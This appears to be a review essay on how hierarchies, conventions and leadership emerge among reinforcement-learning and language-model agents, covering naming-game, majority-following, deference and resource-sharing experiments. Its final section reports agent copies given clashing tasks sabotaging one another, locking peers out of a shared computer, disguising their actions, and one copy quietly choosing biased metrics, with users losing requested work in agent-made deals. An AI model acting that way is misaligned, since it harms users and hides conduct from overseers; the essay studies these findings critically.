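*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper, had already used a formal model to show that groups with more pointless or "silly" rules do better if the rules impose no burden. Other researchers have tried to let agents work out more of the norms themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents access to every punishment in the group and a component that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Norms emerged, but the designers had also built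 in a motive to punish as the group does. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to give their neighbours reputations based only on their own rewards, with no list of norms to start from. These reputations are closer to a social judgement that nobody designed, although a good reputation isn't the same as a high rank.

Such norms might also sustain themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that each punishment strengthens the habit of punishing, and that newcomers pick up both the rule and the habit by watching. The newcomers in the Chicken Coop did something similar, but they learned from how others treated them and could not watch anyone else.

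An agent that has to work out a group's rules may infer some that don't exist. *NormGym* (2026) tested this by having language models work out a hidden norm from social interaction. Of the rules Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended up believing in, 43% were spurious, most often rules about which zones or regions to use. If several agents acted on the same mistaken rule, an observer might take it for one of their customs.

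### Newer experiments on leadership and roles

There appears to be no direct replication of the Chicken Coop and no published failure to reproduce it. Rachum and colleagues report that SocDom, an earlier simulation by Leimar, gave similar results with a different learning method, but SocDom also included simulated evolution and aimed to reproduce animal behaviour. Recent work has mostly moved on to other kinds of order.

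In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. They calculated how much a small change in one agent's position or speed would alter another's action, and called the agent with the most net influence the leader. In one run, agent 1 led while the box moved straight, agent 2 led while the box passed between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again at the end. When the researchers repeated the training from six random starting points, agent 1 led throughout in three cases and the leader changed in the other three.

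This is much weaker evidence of hierarchy than the Chicken Coop. Chen and colleagues count any difference in influence as a hierarchy, and three agents will hardly ever have exactly equal influence. Agents lose 50 points when they collide, so an agent may react strongly to another just to avoid hitting it. Agent 1 also starts closest to the box, which is a simpler explanation for its lead than a social one. Chen and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to agents whose goals differ.

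Developers can also deliberately train agents to lead. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained an agent with partners that varied in how many conventions they could follow. The agent learned to test what each partner could do, leading those that could adapt and following those that couldn't. If agents behave this way, the least flexible one in a group may set the convention because the others can adjust to it.

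Agents can end up in unfair roles even when the same reward rules apply to every agent and no agent dominates another. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), agents specialise in chopping wood, mining stone or building houses, and trade through a market decider that is also learning. Stereotypes about which agents do which jobs persisted across generations and kept some agents from making full use of their skills.

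In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a set of sequential social dilemmas to run much more efficiently and checked that each sets individual interests against collective ones. This should make it easier to repeat experiments like those of Leibo and colleagues across many more settings.

### What these small worlds leave out

Agents in the Chicken Coop formed pecking orders even though they had no language and started out as equals. Artificial agents can therefore do so without having read about bosses and underlings. A ranking among language-model agents could still come from imitation.

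The payoffs in the Chicken Coop also favour inequality. Two peaceful agents get nothing, while a dominant agent and its subordinate get 3 points between them. Agents that took turns at winning would earn as much and share it equally, but turn-taking requires knowing whose turn it is, and these agents can't see earlier rounds. If two of them tried to be fair by each playing Hawk at random half the time, each would lose 1.75 points a round on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents would still form a hierarchy if they could keep a rota, as six software copies with a shared message board easily could.

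High rank also brings no risks or sacrifices in this game. Rachum and colleagues point out that dominant animals often face both, and that animals and people belong to several groups at once and work towards shared goals. They suggest adding these features in future versions. If a dominant agent had to spend time defending its position, for example, it might get less of its assigned work done, and training that rewarded the work could then weaken the hierarchy.

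The result is also hard to extend to language-model agents for a practical reason. The Chicken Coop agents learned over many thousands of rounds, and the algorithm adjusted their networks after every 512 episodes. Most groups of language-model agents meet far less often, and their networks usually stay fixed while they work, so any learned rank would have to be stored in their notes or messages. Researchers could test for this by letting a ranking form and then swapping the names in those records. If the ranks followed the names, the agents would be getting their ranks from the records, as the Chicken Coop agents get theirs from training.

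## Experiments on how language-model agents reach shared conventions

Language-model agents can adapt to one another without further training if they have a record of recent encounters. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed that a short record is enough for a group to agree on a convention. The study used the naming game, which other researchers had already tried on people and on much simpler simulated agents.

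### The naming game

At each step, the program picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent sees the same ten letters in its own random order and chooses one without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt also lists its last five encounters, including both agents' choices and its own score.

The prompt describes a game between two players, without mentioning a group, and asks the model what Player 1 should choose next. The program treats the answer as the agent's move. An agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner, but nobody rewards the group for agreeing. Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points each on average, while every agent in a group that has settled on one letter gains 100 points each time.

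Ashery and colleagues ran the game with three Llama models from Meta and one Claude model from Anthropic, with each group made up of copies of one model. Groups settled on a shared letter whichever model they used. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. With three of the models, groups agreed within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with group size. Groups using Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

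A simple mathematical model of the naming game, with no language model in it, produces much the same curve, so agreement alone is poor evidence of sophisticated social reasoning. The letters that won are more surprising.

### A group preference that single agents don't show

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though all ten were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences can cause this pattern. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. But with ten letters that did not include A, Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference in their first choices, and their groups still favoured particular letters, which Ashery and colleagues call *collective bias*.

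To find out where it came from, they reduced the choice to Q and M and followed Llama 3.1 agents through their first three encounters:

| Encounter | Share choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures do not differ significantly from an even split, but the third does. Agents kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. When both members of a mismatched pair switch, they swap letters, which brings the group no closer to agreement. The outcome then depends on how agents respond to longer histories, and Llama 3.1's responses favored M. Agents that chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, agents went back to Q only 45% of the time. Once M has a small lead, agents match on it more often, so the lead grows.

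The first choices might still reflect a preference too small for the test to detect, but a preference that small would hardly explain a gap of 40 percentage points between mirror-image histories.

Collective bias comes from how a single model responds to certain histories, although it may sound like a preference that belongs to the group and to none of its members. A developer could find it by showing one agent many invented histories, but would miss it by testing only the agent's first choice.

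### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started groups with a convention already in place, so that every agent's record contained only successful matches on one letter. They then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The whole group switched to that letter when there were enough committed agents, and ended up using a mixture of the two when there were fewer.

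The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. With Llama 3, 2% could be enough, which is one agent in a group of 48, while with Llama 2 it could take 67%. The letter that groups tended to favour was harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Controlled experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite for comparison, point to a threshold of about 25%.

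These percentages are only roughly comparable. The Llama 3 agents had a record of three encounters instead of five and played in larger groups. For the other models, the threshold is the smallest share that succeeded within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Committed agents get their convention adopted because they never change their choice, while the others adapt. They don't need status to do this, since no agent knows whom it is playing. If one of the six software copies used only its own format for reporting faults, the other five might all end up using that format without regarding the copy as a leader.

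### Are the models only repeating what they have read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models and asked each whether it recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The agents may therefore be reproducing a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that after a match, the program removes every other word from an agent's stock, which they say makes it trivial that the agent repeats the matching word.

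The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every model said one player in all five trials. The best strategy with one partner can stop a group from agreeing, because different pairs will match on different letters at first, and the group would never agree if every agent stuck to its letter. The team adds that an agent reciting a known result would have no reason to abandon an established convention, yet the agents did so when they met a committed minority.

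The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because the agents could not have learned from a textbook that M should beat Q. It is less convincing about their habit of repeating what worked, which they could easily have learned from their training text. But people bring such knowledge to experiments too, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. The origin of the habit matters a great deal for the claim that AI agents can build a society from scratch, but much less for predicting what agents will do at work, since those agents will have been trained on the same textbooks.

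### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent sees only its own encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead let each agent see what all the others had chosen in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

The group starts evenly divided between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly selected agent receives a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and replies with the one it supports. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, earns no points, and isn't told to agree with anyone. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, with about ten turns per agent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never reached it.

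For nearly every model, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first opinion's lead, the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When β is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

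Suppose 60% of the agents support the first opinion, so its lead, m, is 0.2. If β is 1.5, an agent chooses that opinion with a probability of about 0.65. If all the agents chose on that basis, the expected lead would grow to about 0.29. If β is 0.8, the probability is about 0.58 and the expected lead would shrink to about 0.16. Small leads grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

A lead can grow without reaching full agreement. With a β of 1.5, it levels off at about 0.86, or 93% against 7%, because some agents always choose the minority option. Even when all the others agree, an agent chooses the other option with a probability of 1/(1 + e²ᵝ), which is about 4.7% here, so a group of 50 would have two or three dissenters at a time. Full agreement becomes likely once the expected number of dissenters drops below about one. This happens when β exceeds roughly half the natural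 logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by analysing how the lead fluctuates.

Bigger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. At some size the group can no longer agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The limit tended to rise steeply with a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

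The newest model version in the study dates from June 2024, about two years before publication. If more capable models have continued to reach agreement in larger groups, current models could do so in much larger groups than those tested, but the study did not include current models.

De Marzo and colleagues used simple counting tasks to test whether the weaker models lose track of long lists. They found no major difference between models or list lengths, so poor counting is an unlikely cause. However, a model that can count opinions when asked may still fail to take a long list into account when choosing.

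In another version of the experiment, the program split a group into two factions whenever its members failed to agree. A group of 150 Llama 3 agents split repeatedly until the resulting groups, including one of 25, were small enough to agree. No agent chose to leave, though the result looks like a society dividing into camps.

The comparison with people in the study's title also needs care. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares 1,000 agents with the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can socialise effectively without rigid rules. The human figure concerns relationships, and the study did not test 1,000 people by showing them a list of everyone's choices and asking them to pick a letter.

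### What changes as the group grows

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, returned to the naming game to study much larger groups. They tested four models (Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) on eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a record of up to five encounters, there are 1,365 histories. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to about 10,000 agents, and checked the method against groups of real language-model agents.

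Groups of 24 agents showed three patterns. Some strengthened a preference their members already had, some developed a strong preference although their members started with none, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" in their first choice, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT and Llama had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her", and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

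A group can reverse its members' initial preference because each agent makes only its first choice with an empty record. Its later choices depend on what it has seen and can favour the other word.

Larger groups made the result more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and nearly 100% in groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to either word, but in a large group chance averages out and the model's tendencies determine the result. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Exceptions included large Llama groups that often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

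Group size therefore had nearly opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups have trouble agreeing, while Flint and colleagues found that large groups usually agree, and more predictably than small ones. Flint and colleagues point to how much each agent sees to explain the difference. Each of De Marzo's agents reads the opinions of the whole group, so it has more to read as the group grows, while an agent in the naming game sees five encounters regardless of group size.

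A test with a handful of copies could therefore mislead a developer who plans to run thousands. If six copies settle on a different format for fault reports each time they restart, the model may seem to have no preference, even though a thousand copies might settle on the same format every time.

Flint and colleagues call these mismatches "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from what its members preferred at first. They stress that this is not the same as conflict with human values, and they take no position on which words a group should choose.

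### Staying with a choice that members would not make alone

The opinions in the first majority-following experiment meant nothing, so agents had no reason to resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. They added a second number to the formula, h, for the model's own leaning:

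P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

With a β of 2 and a leaning of 0.2 towards opinion A, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, the same agent chooses A only about 6% of the time. A group that starts with 95% support for B will stay at roughly 94% for a long time, although it would have moved to A from nearly any starting point close to an even split. With a leaning of 0.3, the group would move to A even from 95% support for B.

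The researchers found that a group's starting split affected the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not for others. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards self-identification, but when 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point. The share of opinion pairs in the range where a group can get stuck was more than 60% for Gemma 3, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

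A group can keep an opinion it adopted under outside pressure even after the pressure ends. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that favoured gender self-identification, and the group changed sides. It did not change back when they removed the stubborn agents. None of the remaining agents remembered the stubborn ones, but each could still see a majority for the new opinion. The researchers warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could tip a group this way, although 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50. In the renewable energy case, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

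A group stuck like this keeps supporting something its members would not choose alone, which could be mistaken for having an agenda. But the group doesn't act to protect that position, and dividing the agents evenly again would be enough to reverse it. The researchers also created the lopsided majority that the group started with. These experiments show that a group can hold on to such a position, but not how often a group would reach one unaided.

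### Agreeing on a label and working together

Picking the same letter is far from acting together. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" and says it does not show whether agents can divide up work or reason about what others intend. Öz (2026) adds in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that real cooperation also requires agents to resist the majority when it is wrong, which the experiment did not test. According to Dolan, a related preprint did test this, and models that compared the lengths of lines perfectly when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had done so.

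De Marzo also expects that giving agents goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That is plausible if the agents share a goal, but conflicting goals may make coordination harder. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that open models playing a game with competing preferences mostly failed to agree unless they could communicate with the whole group. Most of the models formed smaller groups in agreement when they could communicate only locally than when they could not communicate.

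Following the majority is the wrong approach for some kinds of joint work. It would help six copies of an agent settle on a format for their reports, but if they chose which bug to work on that way, they would all pick the same one. This may be part of why agents that readily agree on labels still work poorly together. In *CooperBench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, agents that worked together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

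## Experiments on deference and leadership among language-model agents

An agent that follows the majority gives every other agent's opinion the same weight, whereas in a status hierarchy some opinions count for more than others. Researchers have mostly studied status hierarchies by telling language-model agents who ranks above whom and watching what they do.

### A senior and a junior rate a film review

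Sociologists developed *expectation states theory* in the 1970s to explain why, when people who start as equals work on a shared task in a small group, some of them soon talk more and have more influence than the rest. According to the theory, members form expectations about how useful each person's contributions will be. Those who seem promising get more chances to speak and are judged more favorably, so they contribute more, which appears to confirm the expectations. People often base their initial expectations on characteristics such as occupation or gender, even when these have nothing to do with the task.

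In a 1972 experiment, Berger, Cohen and Zelditch led enlisted members of the US Air Force to believe that their partners held a different rank. The two partners judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw each other's answers, and then gave a final answer. Participants deferred more often to partners they thought had a higher rank, although military rank doesn't indicate how well someone can make such judgments.

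*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts this experiment for language models. Two instances rate the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each is then shown its partner's credentials and both ratings, and gives a final rating. An instance counts as deferring if it moves its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some pairs, the prompts call one instance a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The results cover about 500 trials for each combination of models and labels, although the thesis gives 50 in its description of the methods.

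| Models | Labels | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a second copy of it | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a second copy of it | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
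| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points between identical copies. Better arguments can't explain the gap, because the copies exchange only numbers.

The results for unequal models are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label, and labels that contradicted the models' abilities produced no hierarchy. Barkett concludes that ability overrides status and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities.

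Unless its prompt called it the senior, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one, which is not what you would expect from a hierarchy of ability. Deference could have been so much higher in the mixed pairs simply because an instance can't defer when both first ratings are the same, and two copies of one model will probably agree more often than two different models.

The margins of error support this reading. With equal labels, the two copies' rates differed by 1.6 points, give or take 1.3. If the copies had moved independently, the margin would have been about 6 points. A margin of 1.3 is possible only if, in nearly every trial, either both copies moved or neither did. Most likely, both moved whenever their ratings differed. If so, the senior label made GPT-4.1-nano keep its rating in roughly half of its disagreements, and no label affected GPT-3.5-turbo. Even the junior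 copy's higher rate may only mean that the copies disagreed more often at first, because they read their different labels before giving their first ratings.

On either reading, the experimenter created the ranks. The prompts stated whose judgement should take precedence, an instruction the 1972 participants did not need. In a pilot that described only credentials, the gap was 6 points, small enough to be chance. Barkett infers that the models respond to instructions about how to weigh opinions and not to the subtler cues that people pick up, such as a partner's doctorate.

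Current models may also behave differently, because GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4.1-nano was the smallest model in its family in 2025. The task was subjective, and nobody can say whether a review deserves 0.7 or 0.8, so the experiment could not show whether the junior was right to give way. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the original experiment, as Barkett acknowledges.

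The senior label could still cause problems at work. If a company told copy 1 that it was the lead engineer, it might become less willing to drop a wrong diagnosis, even though the title would not make it better at finding bugs.

### Electing a leader to protect a lake

Partners in the film experiment had nothing to gain from rank. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied leaders in a social dilemma, where a group may need someone to coordinate restraint. They extended GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) that tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it.

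Eight agents play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. The game ends after six months, or earlier if the stock falls below a minimum such as 5 tons. At the average factor of 2, a full lake refills if each agent catches no more than 6.25 tons.

In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, and their prompts give them personalities that range from altruistic to competitive. Each month the candidates propose plans and the other four agents vote. The winner becomes the leader, and their plan guides the month's fishing. The leader also sees everyone's true catch and reports on it, honestly or not, but cannot force anyone to follow the plan.

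Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them with 20 agents. They report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total, their measure of welfare, and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. A plain average of the eight sets of results in the paper gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%, so the reported figures may use a different weighting. The benefit varied by model. When prompted to be honest, GPT-4o groups lasted 1.9 months without a leader and 4.5 months with elections. Gemini groups lasted nearly the full six months either way, but caught almost twice as much with elections.

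The elections may explain only part of the difference in results. Every agent in the leaderless groups had a neutral personality, while the groups with elections included candidates whose prompts told them to care about others. Some of the fish may have survived because those candidates took fewer. In seven of the eight sets of results, groups with a permanent prosocial leader, which tries to do well for everyone including itself, caught more than the average group with elections. Groups with a permanent competitive leader usually collapsed in the first month. Voting may help mainly by keeping such leaders out of office, since competitive candidates often got no votes.

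Agents that fish selfishly might still make good leaders in other games. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders did more for the group's survival, possibly because they were better at pressuring others to contribute.

For GPT-4o, the paper reports a Gini index of 0.79 for groups with elections and 0.97 for those with a permanent prosocial leader. It treats higher values as more equal, although 0 means perfect equality in the formula it gives. The second value is also too high for a Gini coefficient, which can't exceed 0.875 in a group of eight. The reported values are almost certainly 1 minus the Gini coefficient, as in the formula that *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives for GovSim. The actual coefficients would then be about 0.21 and 0.03.

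Groups with elections shared their catch less equally than groups with a prosocial leader. Whether they shared it more equally than leaderless groups depended on the model. When the prompts asked for honesty, groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents had a higher Gini coefficient, meaning less equal shares, with elections (0.33) than without a leader (0.14), while Gemini groups had a lower one with elections (0.14) than without a leader (0.35).

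Winning elections did not bring agents a bigger share of the fish. In GPT-4o groups with one prosocial and one competitive candidate, the prosocial candidates did much better in the elections but took only 4.7 tons a month, while the competitive ones took about 11.5. Winning votes did not clearly bring more attention in discussion either. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents named each other or nominated each other to speak next, and found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates. They take this as a sign that losing candidates kept their influence, but agents could also have been naming the competitive candidates to complain about their fishing.

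### Shifting leaders on a shared canvas

The fishing experiment required the agents to have a leader, though they could choose which one. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes sessions in which leaders appeared without any election. Each agent controlled one square of a shared digital canvas and could see the whole picture. Nobody told the agents what to draw. The sessions had 9 to 25 agents and lasted about an hour.

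Auber changed the agents' instructions in four phases. In the first, with no constraints, each agent drew something elaborate of its own and the canvas looked like a jumble. In the second phase, an agent that could not describe the overall picture within a word limit had to copy a neighbour. The drawings became simpler and more alike, and some agents were copied more than others. In the third phase, the agents tried to make the picture surprising but easy to describe, which led several of them to build up a scene of a cat drinking milk.

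In the fourth phase, the agents also had to predict how the picture would change. The system scored their predictions, showed all the agents the ranking, and let them give more attention to the best predictors. Some agents then led while others copied them. When a new pattern took hold elsewhere on the canvas, different agents took the lead. Auber calls this a "proto-hierarchy" and suggests that it reinforces itself, because an agent can predict the picture more easily when others copy it. This resembles the winner effect, except that the advantage disappears when the pattern changes.

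It is doubtful that the agents produced this order by themselves, because a public ranking combined with a way to follow the top-ranked agents comes close to building a status hierarchy into the system. Auber raises the same doubt, but replies that some agents were already being copied more than others in the second phase, before there was any ranking. The public ranking may have amplified this effect or merely made it measurable.

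That reply is weaker than it looks, since some inequality in copying is nearly inevitable. If nine agents each copied one of the other eight at random, the chance that every agent would attract exactly one copier is about 1 in 1,000. The same agents kept attracting copies over several rounds, which is more telling, but Auber did not control for their positions on the canvas or in the prompt. An agent in the middle has more neighbours than one in a corner, which could give it a lasting advantage. Hiding the scores, as Auber proposes, and moving the agents around would be obvious next steps. Auber describes the sessions as exploratory.

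### Groups that received no ranks

Other experiments leave out both the rank and the display. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put language models in a group chat to plan a food delivery app or a festival. Each agent learned from the system prompt only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models coded 13,786 messages from 208 runs for behaviours such as agreeing, making small talk and leading.

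In groups of different models, some agents tried to lead significantly more often than others. No agent did so when working alone. El Kandoussi considers this evidence that the behaviour emerges from interaction, but an agent working alone has nobody to lead, so the result would be expected in any case. The comparison with identical models is more informative. On a scale where 1 means that two agents had the same mix of behaviours, the average similarity was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 among copies of a single Llama model. Most of the differentiation therefore seems to come from differences between the models.

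The coding also records who tried to lead but not whether anyone followed. There is a little evidence of agents reorganising work. El Kandoussi included a model that had been withdrawn from service, so it returned only error messages. In the 21 runs of the main experiment, the other agents responded to its absence 13 times. Usually they only remarked on it, but in three cases an agent explicitly redistributed its tasks.

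*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising work in groups of 4 to 256 agents. In one, a coordinator assigned everyone's roles. In another, agents worked one after another in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or sat the task out. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the fixed order scored 0.875 for quality, as judged by another model, against 0.767 with a coordinator. In a pilot with a smaller model, agents that all chose at once did worst, because they often duplicated one another's roles. The fixed order solved the problem that would lead six copies of a model to pick the same bug because they are identical.

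Dochkina reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously, with their depth rising from 1 to 2 as groups grew. These hierarchies were shallow, and in the best arrangement the researcher had already decided which agent went first. An agent that acts early shapes what is left for the others to do, whether or not they regard it as a leader. In a separate test, freedom to choose roles raised quality slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it by about 10% for GLM-5.

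This experiment and the fishing game both compare groups with and without somebody in charge, with opposite results. One possible reason is that Dochkina's agents shared a task and needed only to avoid duplicating work, which they could do by taking turns in a set order. The fishing agents had conflicting interests, so a common plan may have helped them more.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of agents statistically for coordination and differentiation, and the results also varied by model. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents showed strong evidence of emergent coordination. Groups of Qwen3 agents were less consistent, possibly because each agent got stuck trying to work out what the others would do.

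### Obeying a rank and forming one

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes between how agents behave within a given structure and what structure emerges from their interactions. The clearest results on rank concern behavior within a given structure. Deferring to an assigned rank may require little more than following instructions, which developers train language models to do, whereas a hierarchy forms among equals only if they begin to treat each other differently because of their past interactions.

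Expectation states theory is largely about how equals become unequal, but the film experiment did not test this. Each trial used fresh instances that met once, so no reputation could build up. To test whether ranks form, a researcher could give six identical copies without titles a long series of problems with checkable answers and a shared record of who had been right. The first few problems would be so hard that success was mostly luck. The group would have formed a status hierarchy if the others kept deferring to the lucky copy long after its results had become average, and if a different copy rose to the top when the experiment restarted. If the others stopped deferring once its results declined, they would only have been using the record sensibly.

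Obedience might also help a rank to form. If copy 4 wrote on the message board that it was now the team leader, models that defer to a title in their instructions might also defer to one claimed by a peer, and copy 4 would then become the leader in practice. The experimenter assigned the labels in Barkett's thesis, so it doesn't show whether models would defer to a title that a peer had claimed. Agents can take direction from peers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes this among agents with no assigned roles in a July 2026 incident, but finds no evidence that those giving directions held a stable rank.

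## Experiments on conflict, collusion and failed coordination

Agents also have to deal with one another when their instructions clash and nobody is in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company put copies of its Claude models into disputes, markets and large software projects.

### Three copies with incompatible jobs

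In the experiment on conflict, three copies of one model worked from separate computers on a program that ran on a fourth. Anthropic told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies had any indication that the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model.

Whenever one copy put its version in place, it obstructed the other two. With every model, the copies quickly assumed the obstruction was deliberate and began to sabotage each other. They interfered with each other's programs, tried to lock each other out of the shared computer, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

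Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds. A run ended by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

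The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it describes only how the fights ended. In some of those runs, one copy locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force more quickly.

In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic doesn't say how often they asked, which matters because copies can also make peace without involving their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the Rust copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two copies accepted defeat and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents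 Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, notes that two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a deal among the agents. The users would have been more likely to notice an unresolved fight.

### A fight over assigned tasks

The instructions are enough to explain the sabotage without assuming a struggle for power. Because the program can be in only one language, at least two copies must fail, and a copy that fights for its language is pursuing the goal it was given. The copies also misjudged one another. The word "paranoid" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) is only half right, because the other copies were in the way, but they were following their own orders and had no hostile purpose. In many of the runs that ended well, the copies stopped fighting once they realised this.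 A copy that wanted control of the computer for its own sake would have had less reason to stop.

A researcher could check this explanation by giving all three copies the same language, or by telling them about each other at the start, but Anthropic reports neither comparison. If the copies still sabotaged one another with nothing to fight over, it would be more plausible that they were pursuing a goal nobody had assigned them.

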